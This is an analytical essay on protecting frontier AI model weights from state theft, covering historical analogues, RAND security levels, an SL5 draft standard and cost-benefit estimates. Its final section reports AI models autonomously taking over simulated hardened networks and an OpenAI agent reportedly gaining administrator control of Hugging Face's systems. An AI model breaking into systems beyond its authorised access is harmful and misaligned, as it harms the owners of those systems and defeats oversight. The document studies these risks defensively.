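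People with authorised access started both leaks, so the leaks are better evidence about the risk of sharing weights than about the risk of hacking. Two events are also too few to give a rate, since they are statistically compatible with an underlying average of anything from 0.24 to 7.2 events over the same period. In addition, today's developers guard their best models more closely than Meta guarded LLaMA.

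No theft of a frontier model made headlines in 2026, but it would be unsafe to count 2026 as another year without one. A state that has stolen a model gains by keeping quiet, and so may the victim, if it notices the theft at all. Pain and Romanosky observe that policyholders sometimes withhold details of an incident even from the insurer handling their claim, for fear of exposing sensitive information, damaging their reputation or ending up in court. Even when the victim knows that something has happened, details can take time to emerge. James (2026), in *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, relays a report that after a hack in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, waited ten days to learn whose AI had broken into its systems.

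The absence of publicly reported thefts is weak evidence about the risk of theft. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there are five developers over three years, each with the same constant and independent yearly risk. If every theft becomes public, 15 developer-years without one rule out a yearly risk above 18 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If only one theft in four becomes public, that limit rises to 72 per cent. The record is also consistent with a risk of zero.

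The yearly risks of 10 per cent and 1 per cent tried earlier for the $40 million measure both fall well within that range, so we can't tell from the record whether the measure would pay for itself.

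## How other highly valuable targets have been protected and lost

Because there is so little data on thefts of weights, people who argue about whether a state can be kept out usually turn to other valuable targets. Brundage cited nuclear weapons and website keys as encouraging examples, and Stuxnet as evidence for the other side. Such histories explain how a defence worked or failed in far more detail than claims data do, but they are a bad guide to how often defences fail. Suppose that 200 organisations guard very valuable secrets and ten lose them. If every loss makes the news but only one in 50 successes is written about, a reader hears of ten failures and about four successes, which suggests a failure rate of about 70 per cent instead of the true 5 per cent.

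Thefts that stay secret bias the record in the other direction. We also can't observe what would have happened to the same target without its defences, so any judgement of whether they were worthwhile is partly a guess.

### Nuclear weapons

Mueller and Stewart put the damage from a nuclear bomb in a port at $1 trillion, so a stolen weapon would be worth a great deal to a terrorist group or a hostile state. Governments have guarded tens of thousands of these weapons since 1945, and no one is publicly known to have stolen one.

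The United States protects its nuclear weapons with armed guards, a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon, and coded locks that prevent unauthorised people from detonating many of them. Guarding the sites of the agency that builds the warheads costs roughly $1 billion a year, and the armed forces pay separately to guard the weapons they hold.

Nuclear security has had some embarrassing lapses. In 2007 a US Air Force crew flew six nuclear-armed missiles across the country by mistake, and for about a day and a half nobody noticed that the warheads had left their bunker. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences at a site in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building that stores much of America's bomb-grade uranium. They had no means of getting inside. Still, the perfect record is probably due in part to how few people have seriously tried.

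The hardest test of nuclear security came in 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up with about 30,000 nuclear weapons spread over several new countries. Many of the people guarding them soon went unpaid. The US Congress authorised $400 million for the first year of the Nunn–Lugar programme, which helped secure and dismantle the arsenal, and spending stayed at around that level for two decades. In 1994 American teams flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly guarded warehouse in Kazakhstan. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent all their warheads to Russia.

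No weapon is known to have gone missing, but some nuclear material did. In 1992 an engineer at a plant in Podolsk, near Moscow, took about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in small amounts over several months. The plant's accounts allowed for normal losses of a few per cent, and he stayed within that margin. Police caught him by chance.

Nobody knows what would have happened without the American money. But at $400 million a year, the programme paid for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by at least 0.04 percentage points, or one in 2,500. That seems a modest requirement given the state of some of the sites.

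Nuclear weapons are an imperfect precedent for model weights because a thief has to take the weapon itself. The information needed to build one was protected much less successfully. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American wartime bomb project, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test in 1949 used a close copy. The project had guards, censors and a remote site in the desert, but Fuchs was one of the scientists who had to know the design. His case is a better warning about training methods than about weights, since nobody can memorise a terabyte of numbers. But weights are like the design in that the owner still has them after a theft.

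### The root keys behind internet certificates

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a particular encryption key belongs to that bank. Companies and non-profits called certificate authorities sign these statements. Each authority's signatures depend ultimately on a root key, a secret number a few hundred bytes long. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of the roots they trust, so somebody who copied one of these keys could impersonate almost any website, and a state could use that ability to read its citizens' email.

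An authority creates its root key in a ceremony. Several employees meet in a secure room and follow a written script, while an auditor watches or a camera records them. A tamper-resistant device generates the key and is designed never to release it in readable form. No employee can activate the device alone, because each holds only one of the cards or codes it requires. After the ceremony, the device goes into a safe, disconnected from any network.

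The domain name system, the internet's address book, also has a root key with a similar routine. Its guardians meet four times a year at one of two American sites, and at least three of that site's seven outside volunteers have to take part. In February 2020 they had to postpone a ceremony for several days because a safe wouldn't open, a tolerable delay for a key that people use only four times a year.

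A certificate authority can keep its root key, the hardest one to replace, in a safe because it almost never uses it. The root key signs a few intermediate keys, which the authority uses constantly to sign certificates for websites. If a thief copies an intermediate key, the authority can cancel it and use the root key to approve a new one.

Protecting root keys is cheap. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, budgeted $3.6 million for its whole operation in 2019, when it served more than 150 million websites. Guarding its root keys must have cost only part of that. There is no well-known case of anyone copying a root key that the major browsers trusted. Because so many people rely on these keys, few security measures probably offer a better return.

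Attackers have instead gone after the machines that use the keys. In 2011 an intruder took control of the servers of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and had them sign more than 500 false certificates without needing to copy the keys. Somebody used one of these certificates to intercept the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, nearly all in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt within weeks. Browser makers have since pushed authorities to list new certificates in public logs, where a website's owner can spot a false one.

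Keys in constant use have a worse record. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The key belonged to an online service that verified customers' logins, and Microsoft should have retired it two years earlier. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, and a government review in 2024 found that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

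### The Office of Personnel Management

Americans who need a security clearance fill in a form of more than 100 pages about their relatives, debts, foreign contacts, drug use and mental health. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency, kept these forms and the background investigators' findings. A foreign intelligence service could use them to identify people with access to secrets and find ways to put pressure on them.

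OPM protected the files badly. According to a 2016 report by the House of Representatives' oversight committee, OPM was spending about $7 million a year on cybersecurity, less than other federal agencies. Its inspector general had warned of weaknesses for years. Most employees could log in with only a password.

In March 2014 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) learned that an intruder was in its network. Its staff watched the intruder for two months and then forced them out. By then a second intruder, probably connected with the first, had logged in with a contractor's credentials and left a way back in. The second intruder copied background-check files in the summer of 2014, and OPM didn't notice until April 2015. The files covered 21.5 million people, and the intruder also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China, which denied that its government was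 responsible.

The victims can change their passwords but not their fingerprints or family history. The government signed a $133 million contract to protect them from identity theft and later agreed to pay $63 million to settle a lawsuit. Neither payment reduced the loss to American intelligence, which reportedly withdrew some officers from Beijing as a precaution.

OPM's defences were so weak that the theft doesn't show that strong ones would have failed. The committee concluded that requiring a second proof of identity from early 2014 could have prevented or delayed the theft. Suppose that OPM had doubled its cybersecurity budget for the previous five years, at a cost of $35 million. The contract and the settlement alone came to $196 million, so the extra spending would have paid for itself if it had cut the chance of the theft by 18 percentage points. This calculation benefits from hindsight,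 because it starts from a target that somebody did attack, but it also leaves out most of the damage.

### Natanz

In late 2009, Iran's plant at Natanz had about 9,000 centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel or, at higher purity, for bombs. Iran put the main halls underground beneath metres of concrete, surrounded the site with anti-aircraft guns and kept the control computers off the internet. Iran hasn't published the cost.

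Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, reached the control systems at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though they were not connected to the internet. Somebody carried it in, knowingly or not, and the usual explanation is that it came in on contractors' equipment. The program then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The staff could see machines breaking but apparently didn't know why until outside researchers found the program in 2010.

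How much this achieved is still disputed. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 centrifuges. In 2013 the researcher Ivanka Barzashka argued that any setback was brief, because Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising over the period.

The attackers' costs are uncertain too. The reported figure of around a billion dollars would put Stuxnet at the top of RAND's scale. Symantec, a security company that analyzed the program, guessed that five to ten core developers had spent about six months on it. Their work would have cost only a few million dollars, though that leaves out the intelligence work and the testing on real centrifuges. Nobody has published the actual costs, so Stuxnet can't be taken as proof of what a billion dollars can do.

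The defences at Natanz had some value to Iran, even though the plant is the standard example of a failed defence. An open, connected plant would have been much easier to sabotage, and one above ground would have been easier to bomb. The attackers instead chose a slow, covert method that damaged perhaps a ninth of the centrifuges, which Iran could replace. The plant operated for another 15 years before Israel and the United States bombed it in June 2025.

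An isolated network is a greater obstacle to stealing model weights than it was to sabotaging the centrifuges at Natanz. The saboteurs only had to get a program in, whereas a thief would also have to get terabytes of data out. But a model that serves the public can't be on an isolated network.

### Binance

The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, is the most recent of these cases, and its timing is the best documented. Binance held about $171 billion in assets, according to CBS News' *Binance customers withdraw more than $4.6 billion after crypto heist*. On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion, or nearly 4 per cent of that. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group that has robbed such companies for years. North Korea denied it.

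*Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarises the company's own investigation. In June an engineer installed a fake version of a popular AI coding tool. Binance's security team noticed and replaced the computer, but by then the hackers had learned who else worked on the team that looks after the company's wallets, the systems that hold and move its currency. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, downloaded a test assignment from a fake employer. Binance's security software missed the malicious code in it. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer to take over two more, and nine days later they started moving money.

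Binance also said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during 2026. If one other succeeded, Binance stopped 98 per cent of them. A company that faces 58 independent attempts a year would have to stop about 99.8 per cent to keep the yearly chance of a success down to 10 per cent. These attempts weren't independent, because what the hackers learned in June helped them in October, even though Binance had detected the June intrusion and dealt with the computer. Lohn's layered defences are much weaker against attackers who learn in this way.

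The hackers took 233 million units of one currency in four minutes. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026; the title's sum is in Singapore dollars) reports that an internal alert about large transfers started an investigation, but the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Binance lost time because it had no procedure ready for withdrawing the permissions the hackers were using and had to invent one. The hackers took about $400 million in the first transactions and $1.4 billion in bitcoin soon afterwards, leaving more than $4.5 billion that Binance could still have saved.

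A rehearsed procedure might have been excellent value. If it had cost $10 million a year and Binance had expected to need it once a century, saving $1 billion on that one occasion would have covered the cost.

Other parts of the defence did limit the loss. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours, said there was no evidence that anyone had copied the private keys to its wallets. As at DigiNotar, the hackers had used a system that could sign on the company's behalf, so Binance could stop the theft by revoking access. Exchanges also usually keep most of their currency in wallets with no internet connection, which probably explains why the thieves got only a small share of Binance's holdings.

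Stolen money is also easier to recover than stolen information. Binance and other platforms quickly froze about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent of the stolen funds. By 23 November American authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026). Frozen money can take a long time to come back. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) describes the return of $28 million in early December as the first major recovery.

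Binance didn't wait for it and promised to cover all losses itself. On 12 November it announced that it had replaced everything stolen, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. Customers withdrew $4.6 billion after the theft but deposited more than $1 billion, and the exchange survived. Its earlier security spending was probably worthwhile if it kept even one of the 57 failed attempts from ending in a similar theft.

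### How weights compare

The table sets the five assets beside the weights of a model that serves the public.

| Asset | Who or what needs direct access | How often it is used | Would the owner notice a loss? | Can the owner put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Small vetted crews | Almost never | Yes, at the next check | Only by getting the weapon back |
| Root keys | A few people and an offline device | A few times a year at most | Misuse probably, copying perhaps not | Yes, with a new key, though slowly |
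| Clearance files | Many officials, investigators and contractors | Daily | Only by spotting the intruder | No |
| Natanz centrifuges | Operators, contractors and control computers | Constantly | The damage, but not its cause | Yes, with new machines |
| Binance's wallets | A few engineers and a signing service | Constantly | Within minutes | Partly, and the rest with money |
| Model weights | Few people but many servers | Constantly | Only by spotting the intruder or the traffic | No |

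Weights resemble root keys in the respect that Brundage cared about, since hardly anyone needs to handle them. Many of the precautions for root keys also apply to weights, such as requiring several people to approve any access and keeping secrets in hardware that can use them without releasing them. OPM could not have restricted access to its files nearly as tightly, because investigators had to read them.

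A certificate authority can keep its root key offline because it uses lesser keys for daily work, and a cryptocurrency exchange can keep most of its currency offline, but a developer needs all of a model's weights to serve customers. The developer could instead keep its strongest model on a few isolated machines and sell access to a smaller model trained on the stronger one's outputs. A thief who broke into the public servers would then get only the smaller model. The developer would give up whatever customers would have paid for the stronger model, which could easily be the largest cost of the arrangement.

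If a thief copies the weights, the outcome is closest to the OPM case. The owner may not know for months, and can't cancel the copy or issue a replacement. A developer therefore has much more to gain than Binance from making sure that intruders who can use the secret can't copy it. A hacker who controls a model server can do harm with the model only until somebody shuts off the access, while a thief with a copy can keep using it.

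A two-terabyte file takes about 27 minutes to leave over a connection of ten gigabits per second. To give its staff four hours to respond, as long as Binance's needed, a developer would have to limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to about 1.1 gigabits per second, or less if the thief could compress the file. Such a limit would interfere little with servers that mostly send out text. It would not stop a thief as patient as the engineer in Podolsk, who took amounts too small to show up in the accounts.

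Most of these attackers also got in through someone with legitimate access. Fuchs worked on the bomb, OPM's second intruder used a contractor's login, and Binance's attackers tricked an engineer with a fake job opening. A developer that gives only 20 people access to its weights still has to guard against attacks through those people's computers, suppliers and job offers. But it can spend far more on securing each person than OPM could on each user of its files.

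## Expert judgement on what would stop a state and what it would cost

None of the assets in those histories was a huge file that has to stay online and that its owner can't replace once somebody copies it. Researchers have therefore asked people who attack or defend computer systems for a living what would protect such a file.

### How RAND gathered its judgements

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security for national security agencies, and another six were prominent in the security industry. Four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialized in insider threats.

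The study lists 38 kinds of attack in nine groups, including stealing passwords, tampering with suppliers' products, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. An attack was included if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to become practical, or if several of them vouched for it based on unpublished knowledge.

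The experts then judged how feasible each attack was for each of RAND's five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They saw provisional scores, objected to those they thought wrong and argued about them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rounded "center of mass" of opinion. RAND disregarded any opinion that known attacks contradicted.

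Eight of the 38 attacks got the lowest score for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal syndicates but a higher one for state attackers. A company that prepares only for criminals would have no reason to defend against those eight. For the same reason, a developer can't reach SL4 just by doing more of what it did for SL3.

### What separates SL3, SL4 and SL5

RAND used the scores to decide which defences belong at which level. In general, a defence against a particular attack first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. RAND then adjusted the result through further rounds of consultation.

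| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |
| Where the weights are | In a central, restricted store | In an isolated store, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | On a network with no outside connection |
| Access for staff | Only through software that makes copying hard | Through specialised hardware | Supervised for everyone |
| Suppliers | As secure as the developer itself | Audited down to the code in their hardware | In-house or extremely reliable |

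At SL3, a developer has to assume that the attacker may already be inside or may know of an unreported flaw, so it reduces the number of people and programs that can access the weights. At SL4, it also stops trusting ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at critical points. At SL5, it isolates the weights completely, except for copies that serve customers. RAND said that protecting those copies to SL5 would need more research, and that nobody could yet reach SL5.

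The number of layers doubles at each step, which suggests how much stronger the experts think state attackers are. Eight independent layers that each fail two times out of three stop about as many attempts as two that each fail one time in five.

### What the scores can't tell a developer

A cost-benefit calculation requires the chance of theft before and after an improvement in security. Each score describes a single attack by the most capable members of an attacker class against an average technology company with only SL1 protection, so the scores don't show how much a developer would reduce its risk by moving from SL3 to SL4.

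An attack also counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights without reaching them. If a theft takes three steps and each works 80 per cent of the time, the whole theft works only 51 per cent of the time. But a thief may have many independent routes to the weights and need only one to work. A table of feasible steps doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

Averaging also hides disagreement. An attack that half the experts scored 1 and half scored 5 would average 3, the same as an attack that everyone scored 3. RAND reports that the experts' opinions were fairly close on amateurs and criminals but much further apart on states. They differed most about attacks outside ordinary hacking, such as those using physical access, suppliers or spies. These are also among the attacks with the least public evidence, and many of the national security experts said that most top-level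 state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND thought its scores were more likely to understate the threat than overstate it.

Experts disagreed most about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Either view is a reason not to pay extra for SL5, which makes sense only to someone whose view falls between the two.

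An earlier example estimated that a $30 billion SL5 facility would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 per cent to 2, and so break even if a theft would do $37.5 billion of damage. Suppose a developer considers three views equally plausible: that this estimate is right, that SL3 is enough, and that nothing works. The expected reduction in risk is then a third of 8 percentage points. The developer can still decide whether to build despite this disagreement, but a theft would have to do $112.5 billion of damage for the facility to break even.

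The panel's judgement is more useful for finding gaps. A developer can check its defences against the 38 attacks to see whether it has ignored any. Many experts also independently prioritised modern, well-run basic security systems and confidential computing, the latter of which Brundage also wanted. They agreed less about which measures at each level contributed most to security, so a developer that can afford only half of a level's measures will get little help from the study in choosing them.

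### A draft standard for SL5

RAND's levels were only rough benchmarks. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the highest level into a first set of detailed requirements. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies, former officials and data-centre operators. The draft has 43 controls in ten families, all adapted from a US government catalogue of security measures or its supplement on suppliers. It covers only the measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips.

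The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", isolated areas that hold the machines with direct access to the most sensitive models. Each enclave occupies a single site, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. That limit should make stealing the weights electronically impractically slow, even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the thief.

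This design is for models that a company uses internally, especially to automate its own AI research. The public can't reach any part of the network, so a developer that put its best model there couldn't sell access to it in the usual way, though Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to account for a growing share of a frontier model's value.

They acknowledge several uncertainties. Private companies may be unable to vet employees well enough without government help. Screening incoming data for hidden attacks on the models may require a scientific breakthrough. Encrypted links between distant sites may not keep out a state, and without them, training a model across several sites could be impractical. Current AI chips also lack some protections the draft requires, and a developer has to ask for these while the manufacturer is still designing the chip.

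The Task Force wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, estimates that AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. It estimates that SL5 would need government support and take at least five years, which means mid-2031 at the earliest.

The later date seems more likely, because the earlier one is a goal and depends on solving several problems that the draft leaves open. Yet according to Thiergart and colleagues, OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028. The models that most need SL5 could therefore exist for about three years before anyone can protect them to that standard. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project page from the Institute for Security and Technology, also says that SL5 will probably come too late on the current path.

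These documents don't independently confirm RAND's findings. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, is also a senior author of *AI Security Priorities*. Vijay Bolina, Jason Clinton and Phil Venables, all current or former security executives, contributed to both the 2024 study and the draft standard. *AI Security Priorities* discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing to AI developers and could gain from the paper's recommendations. One of them, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote the 2024 study.

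The four documents deserve less weight than four separate studies because the groups that wrote them overlap. Their judgements could still be right, and some overlap is to be expected because few people know both frontier AI and state hacking well.

### Why ideas are harder to protect than weights

A state that can't copy a model's weights might steal the methods behind it and train its own. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to cover these "algorithmic insights", using the opinions of 20 experts. They list 44 kinds of attack and five levels of protection that build on the levels for weights.

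Brundage worries that an employee can remember a method and pass it on. The method may also exist as code, in a design document and on a slide, and a thief needs only one of these. Outsiders can sometimes work out part of it from how the finished model behaves. The most valuable ideas aren't necessarily the largest or the hardest to steal. Workshop participants said that the transformer, the basic idea behind today's language models, could have leaked in a casual conversation at a party.

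The experts rated attacks through people and careless procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These scores need even more care than the earlier ones because each expert answered only yes or no on whether an attack was feasible, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. A high score therefore means that many experts thought an attack feasible, not that it would usually work.

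The main defence is to divide up knowledge so that few people know a whole method. At the two lower levels, this is mostly routine good practice. At the two highest, a developer might have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations, which would interfere with their work more than securing a file does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably protect its weights to level 4 and its ideas only to level 2.

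Weight security can achieve less if a state can steal the training methods instead. Suppose that a state has enough chips and skilled people, and that stolen methods would let it train a similar model in six months for $500 million. Perfect protection for the weights would then delay the state by six months and make it spend $500 million, but it would still get the capability. Weight security is worth more against a state that is short of chips, because that state can't do much with the methods.

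Ideas also go out of date. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Keeping a method secret for a year or two may preserve most of its value, which makes modest protection more attractive than trying to keep everything secret forever.

### What the protection would cost

The largest published estimate of the direct cost is tens of billions of dollars, from Nevo's essay for IFP. He has in mind government-owned data centres that companies would help run, as contractors run America's national laboratories.

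His figure covers building full-scale SL5 facilities and doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of an ordinary data centre. A developer that needs a data centre anyway should count only the difference. If a secure facility costs $30 billion and an ordinary one of the same size costs $25 billion, security costs $5 billion. The facility in the earlier example would then break even at $6.25 billion of damage instead of $37.5 billion. A reliable estimate of this difference would be more useful than a more exact total for deciding whether SL5 is worth its price.

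Costs at the lower levels are less clear, because RAND says only that they rise significantly from one level to the next. *AI Security Priorities* ranks proposals by cost-effectiveness, but its "cost" includes effort and difficulty of coordination as well as money, and proposals score higher if few people are already working on them. An online hub of security resources ranked first, while confidential computing, which ranked fourth for importance, didn't make the top ten. A measure that ranks low on that list could still be a good investment for a developer with weights to protect.

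Brundage thought slower research was a bigger drawback than the security budget. RAND's experts argued most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most harm productivity and collaboration, and their estimates of that harm varied widely. RAND gives no figure for the harm, and Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what their requirements would cost.

A rough calculation shows why Brundage may be right. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead. If the yearly chance of theft is 10 per cent, the developer can expect to lose 0.4 months of lead a year to theft. Security that slowed research by 10 per cent would set it back 1.2 months a year, three times as much. Even security that removed the risk entirely would be worth having only if it slowed research by less than about 3 per cent.

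That comparison counts only the developer's lead. Harm to outsiders could easily justify a greater slowdown, and a rule that slowed all competitors equally would leave the lead intact. A theft might also reduce the lead by less than the full four months, since the thief wouldn't get all of the developer's know-how. But the calculation explains why a company might refuse a security measure that looks cheap in its budget.

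How much a limit on outgoing data disrupts a developer depends on what the developer is doing. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful and nearly harmless, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. A developer that wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least a year can let out at most about 63 kilobytes a second, or roughly 16,000 tokens at four bytes each. If an AI agent produces 50 tokens a second, about 320 agents can send out their work at once. That is plenty for a small team but far too few for a company that runs many thousands of agents. Accepting a minimum theft time of one month would allow about 3,900. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the traffic by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave.

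Screening staff as thoroughly as the government does would also make hiring harder. Ordinary employers check little more than criminal records and past jobs, and some good researchers would presumably fail the stricter checks or refuse to take them. The draft standard doesn't settle how to screen people who aren't American citizens, which matters to any developer that recruits internationally. But the benefit of screening could be large. *AI Security Priorities* cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China.

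The security rules would also make daily work harder. Under the draft standard, at least two people with the highest clearance must be present in the secure area, and everyone else needs an escort. The standard bans wireless devices and video calls there. Nobody can write and run code interactively beside the weights, because every program must first pass tests and get a digital signature. At SL5, RAND would also keep outside equipment off the isolated network, even when engineers needed it to diagnose a serious failure, so breakdowns could last longer.

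A developer can avoid some of these costs by keeping most work away from the weights. The draft standard lets researchers test new code quickly in the wider network, and less sensitive models can stay outside the enclaves. RAND also thought that well-designed ways of using the weights without copying them would greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity. These arrangements take time to design, so a developer has reason to start before it needs them.

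### Paying now for a choice later

To address these costs, Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to use them. Under his plan for IFP, the United States would fund research on secure hardware and software, study how to build a secure data centre, and then build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them.

Like a financial option, this costs money even if nobody uses it, and it is most valuable when the future is uncertain. An invented example shows when it would be worth the money.

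Suppose nobody knows whether a model that needs SL5 will appear within three years. Securing it costs $30 billion, whenever that happens. Until the security is ready, the model stays switched off, which costs society $8 billion a year. Starting from nothing, the security takes five years to build. Developing the tools now costs $2 billion and cuts the wait to six months. Building and using SL5 facilities now avoids any wait but slows research in the meantime, which costs $5 billion.

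If p is the chance that such a model appears, the expected costs in billions of dollars are:

Do nothing now: p × (30 + 40) = 70p

Develop the tools now: 2 + p × (30 + 4) = 2 + 34p

Use SL5 now: 30 + 5 = 35

Developing the tools is the cheapest option if p is between about 6 and 97 per cent. At 30 per cent, it costs $12.2 billion on average, compared with $21 billion for doing nothing. Even if the research might fail and leave the country no better prepared, it is still worth the money at p = 30 per cent as long as it works about one time in five.

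The least realistic assumption is that $2 billion of research could cut the wait to six months. The Task Force hopes developers could switch to SL5 that quickly, and the Institute for Security and Technology gives a range of three to six months. But Thiergart and colleagues stress that nobody can add secure buildings and suitable chips at short notice. A developer that wants to switch within six months needs to have most of them already.

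If $20 billion of the $30 billion has to be spent in advance and only $10 billion can be spent later, the expected cost of the option becomes 20 + 14p billion dollars.

| Chance that the model appears | Do nothing now | Develop the tools only | Build most of it in advance | Use SL5 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion | $20.7 billion | $35 billion |
| 30% | $21 billion | $12.2 billion | $24.2 billion | $35 billion |
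| 60% | $42 billion | $22.4 billion | $28.4 billion | $35 billion |

Building in advance now beats doing nothing only if the chance is above about 36 per cent. Nevo's case is therefore very strong for research and design, and for small pilots if they are cheap, but weaker for full-scale construction. His plan partly reflects this, since it puts the feasibility study and the pilots first. A pilot that could run one dangerous model would also shorten the wait without the cost of a full-scale facility.

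The example also assumes that somebody recognises the dangerous model in time and is willing to switch it off. Suppose the developer instead runs it for a year under ordinary security before anyone decides to act, with a 10 per cent chance of a theft that does $100 billion of damage. If such a model appears, this delay adds an expected $10 billion to the cost of every plan except using SL5 from the start. Using SL5 immediately is then cheaper than developing the tools if p is above 75 per cent, rather than 97 per cent.

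A developer may also decline the option because of the same competition that makes it underspend on security today. Nevo leaves open whether governments should eventually require SL5, pay companies to adopt it or let them choose. If governments let companies choose, the tools could be ready but go unused.

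## What attacks now cost and what copying without theft can achieve

In 2024, RAND's experts judged attackers by the people and money they could put into an operation. AI models can now do some of those people's work, and testers have begun to measure what that costs. Rival companies have been copying part of the leading models' ability by asking them questions. Cheaper attacks put weights at greater risk, but a thief gains less by stealing them as copying gets easier.

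### A hardened network for $168

On 1 December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. The imaginary company does sensitive commercial research, and AISI told each model to take control of the research systems without telling it how. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), nobody had planted a way into the network.

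| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (older) | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Its 12 successes in 12 runs rule out a success rate below about 78 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, though they don't prove that it always succeeds.

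*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software but had no person or AI to respond to intrusions. One standard Windows protection was off because it clashed with the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

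For model weights, the most important limitation of these tests is that they had no security team. Fifteen hours is long enough for somebody to notice an intruder, and in Lohn's calculations even a 5 per cent chance of detecting each attempt made a layered defence very strong. The models also had only to gain control of the systems, while a thief would still have to get terabytes of data out. But AISI thought that better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve on these results.

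AI attacks have also worked outside simulations. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an OpenAI agent gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems.

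The pace of change matters as much as the price. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, an easier AISI simulation of a 32-step attack on a weakly defended network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts at a task that AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. A later version succeeded in six of ten and was the first to solve a simulated industrial control system, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

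AISI also estimates the longest security tasks that models can complete four times out of five, measured by how long the tasks take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. That revision raises the projected increase over a year from nearly threefold to almost sixfold.

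The security testing company Irregular tested two of these models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on its hard challenges rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither model solved any of the challenges it rated "elite". If that kind of work distinguishes the best state services, AI may so far have done more to move amateurs and criminals towards the middle of RAND's scale than to strengthen the attackers at the top.

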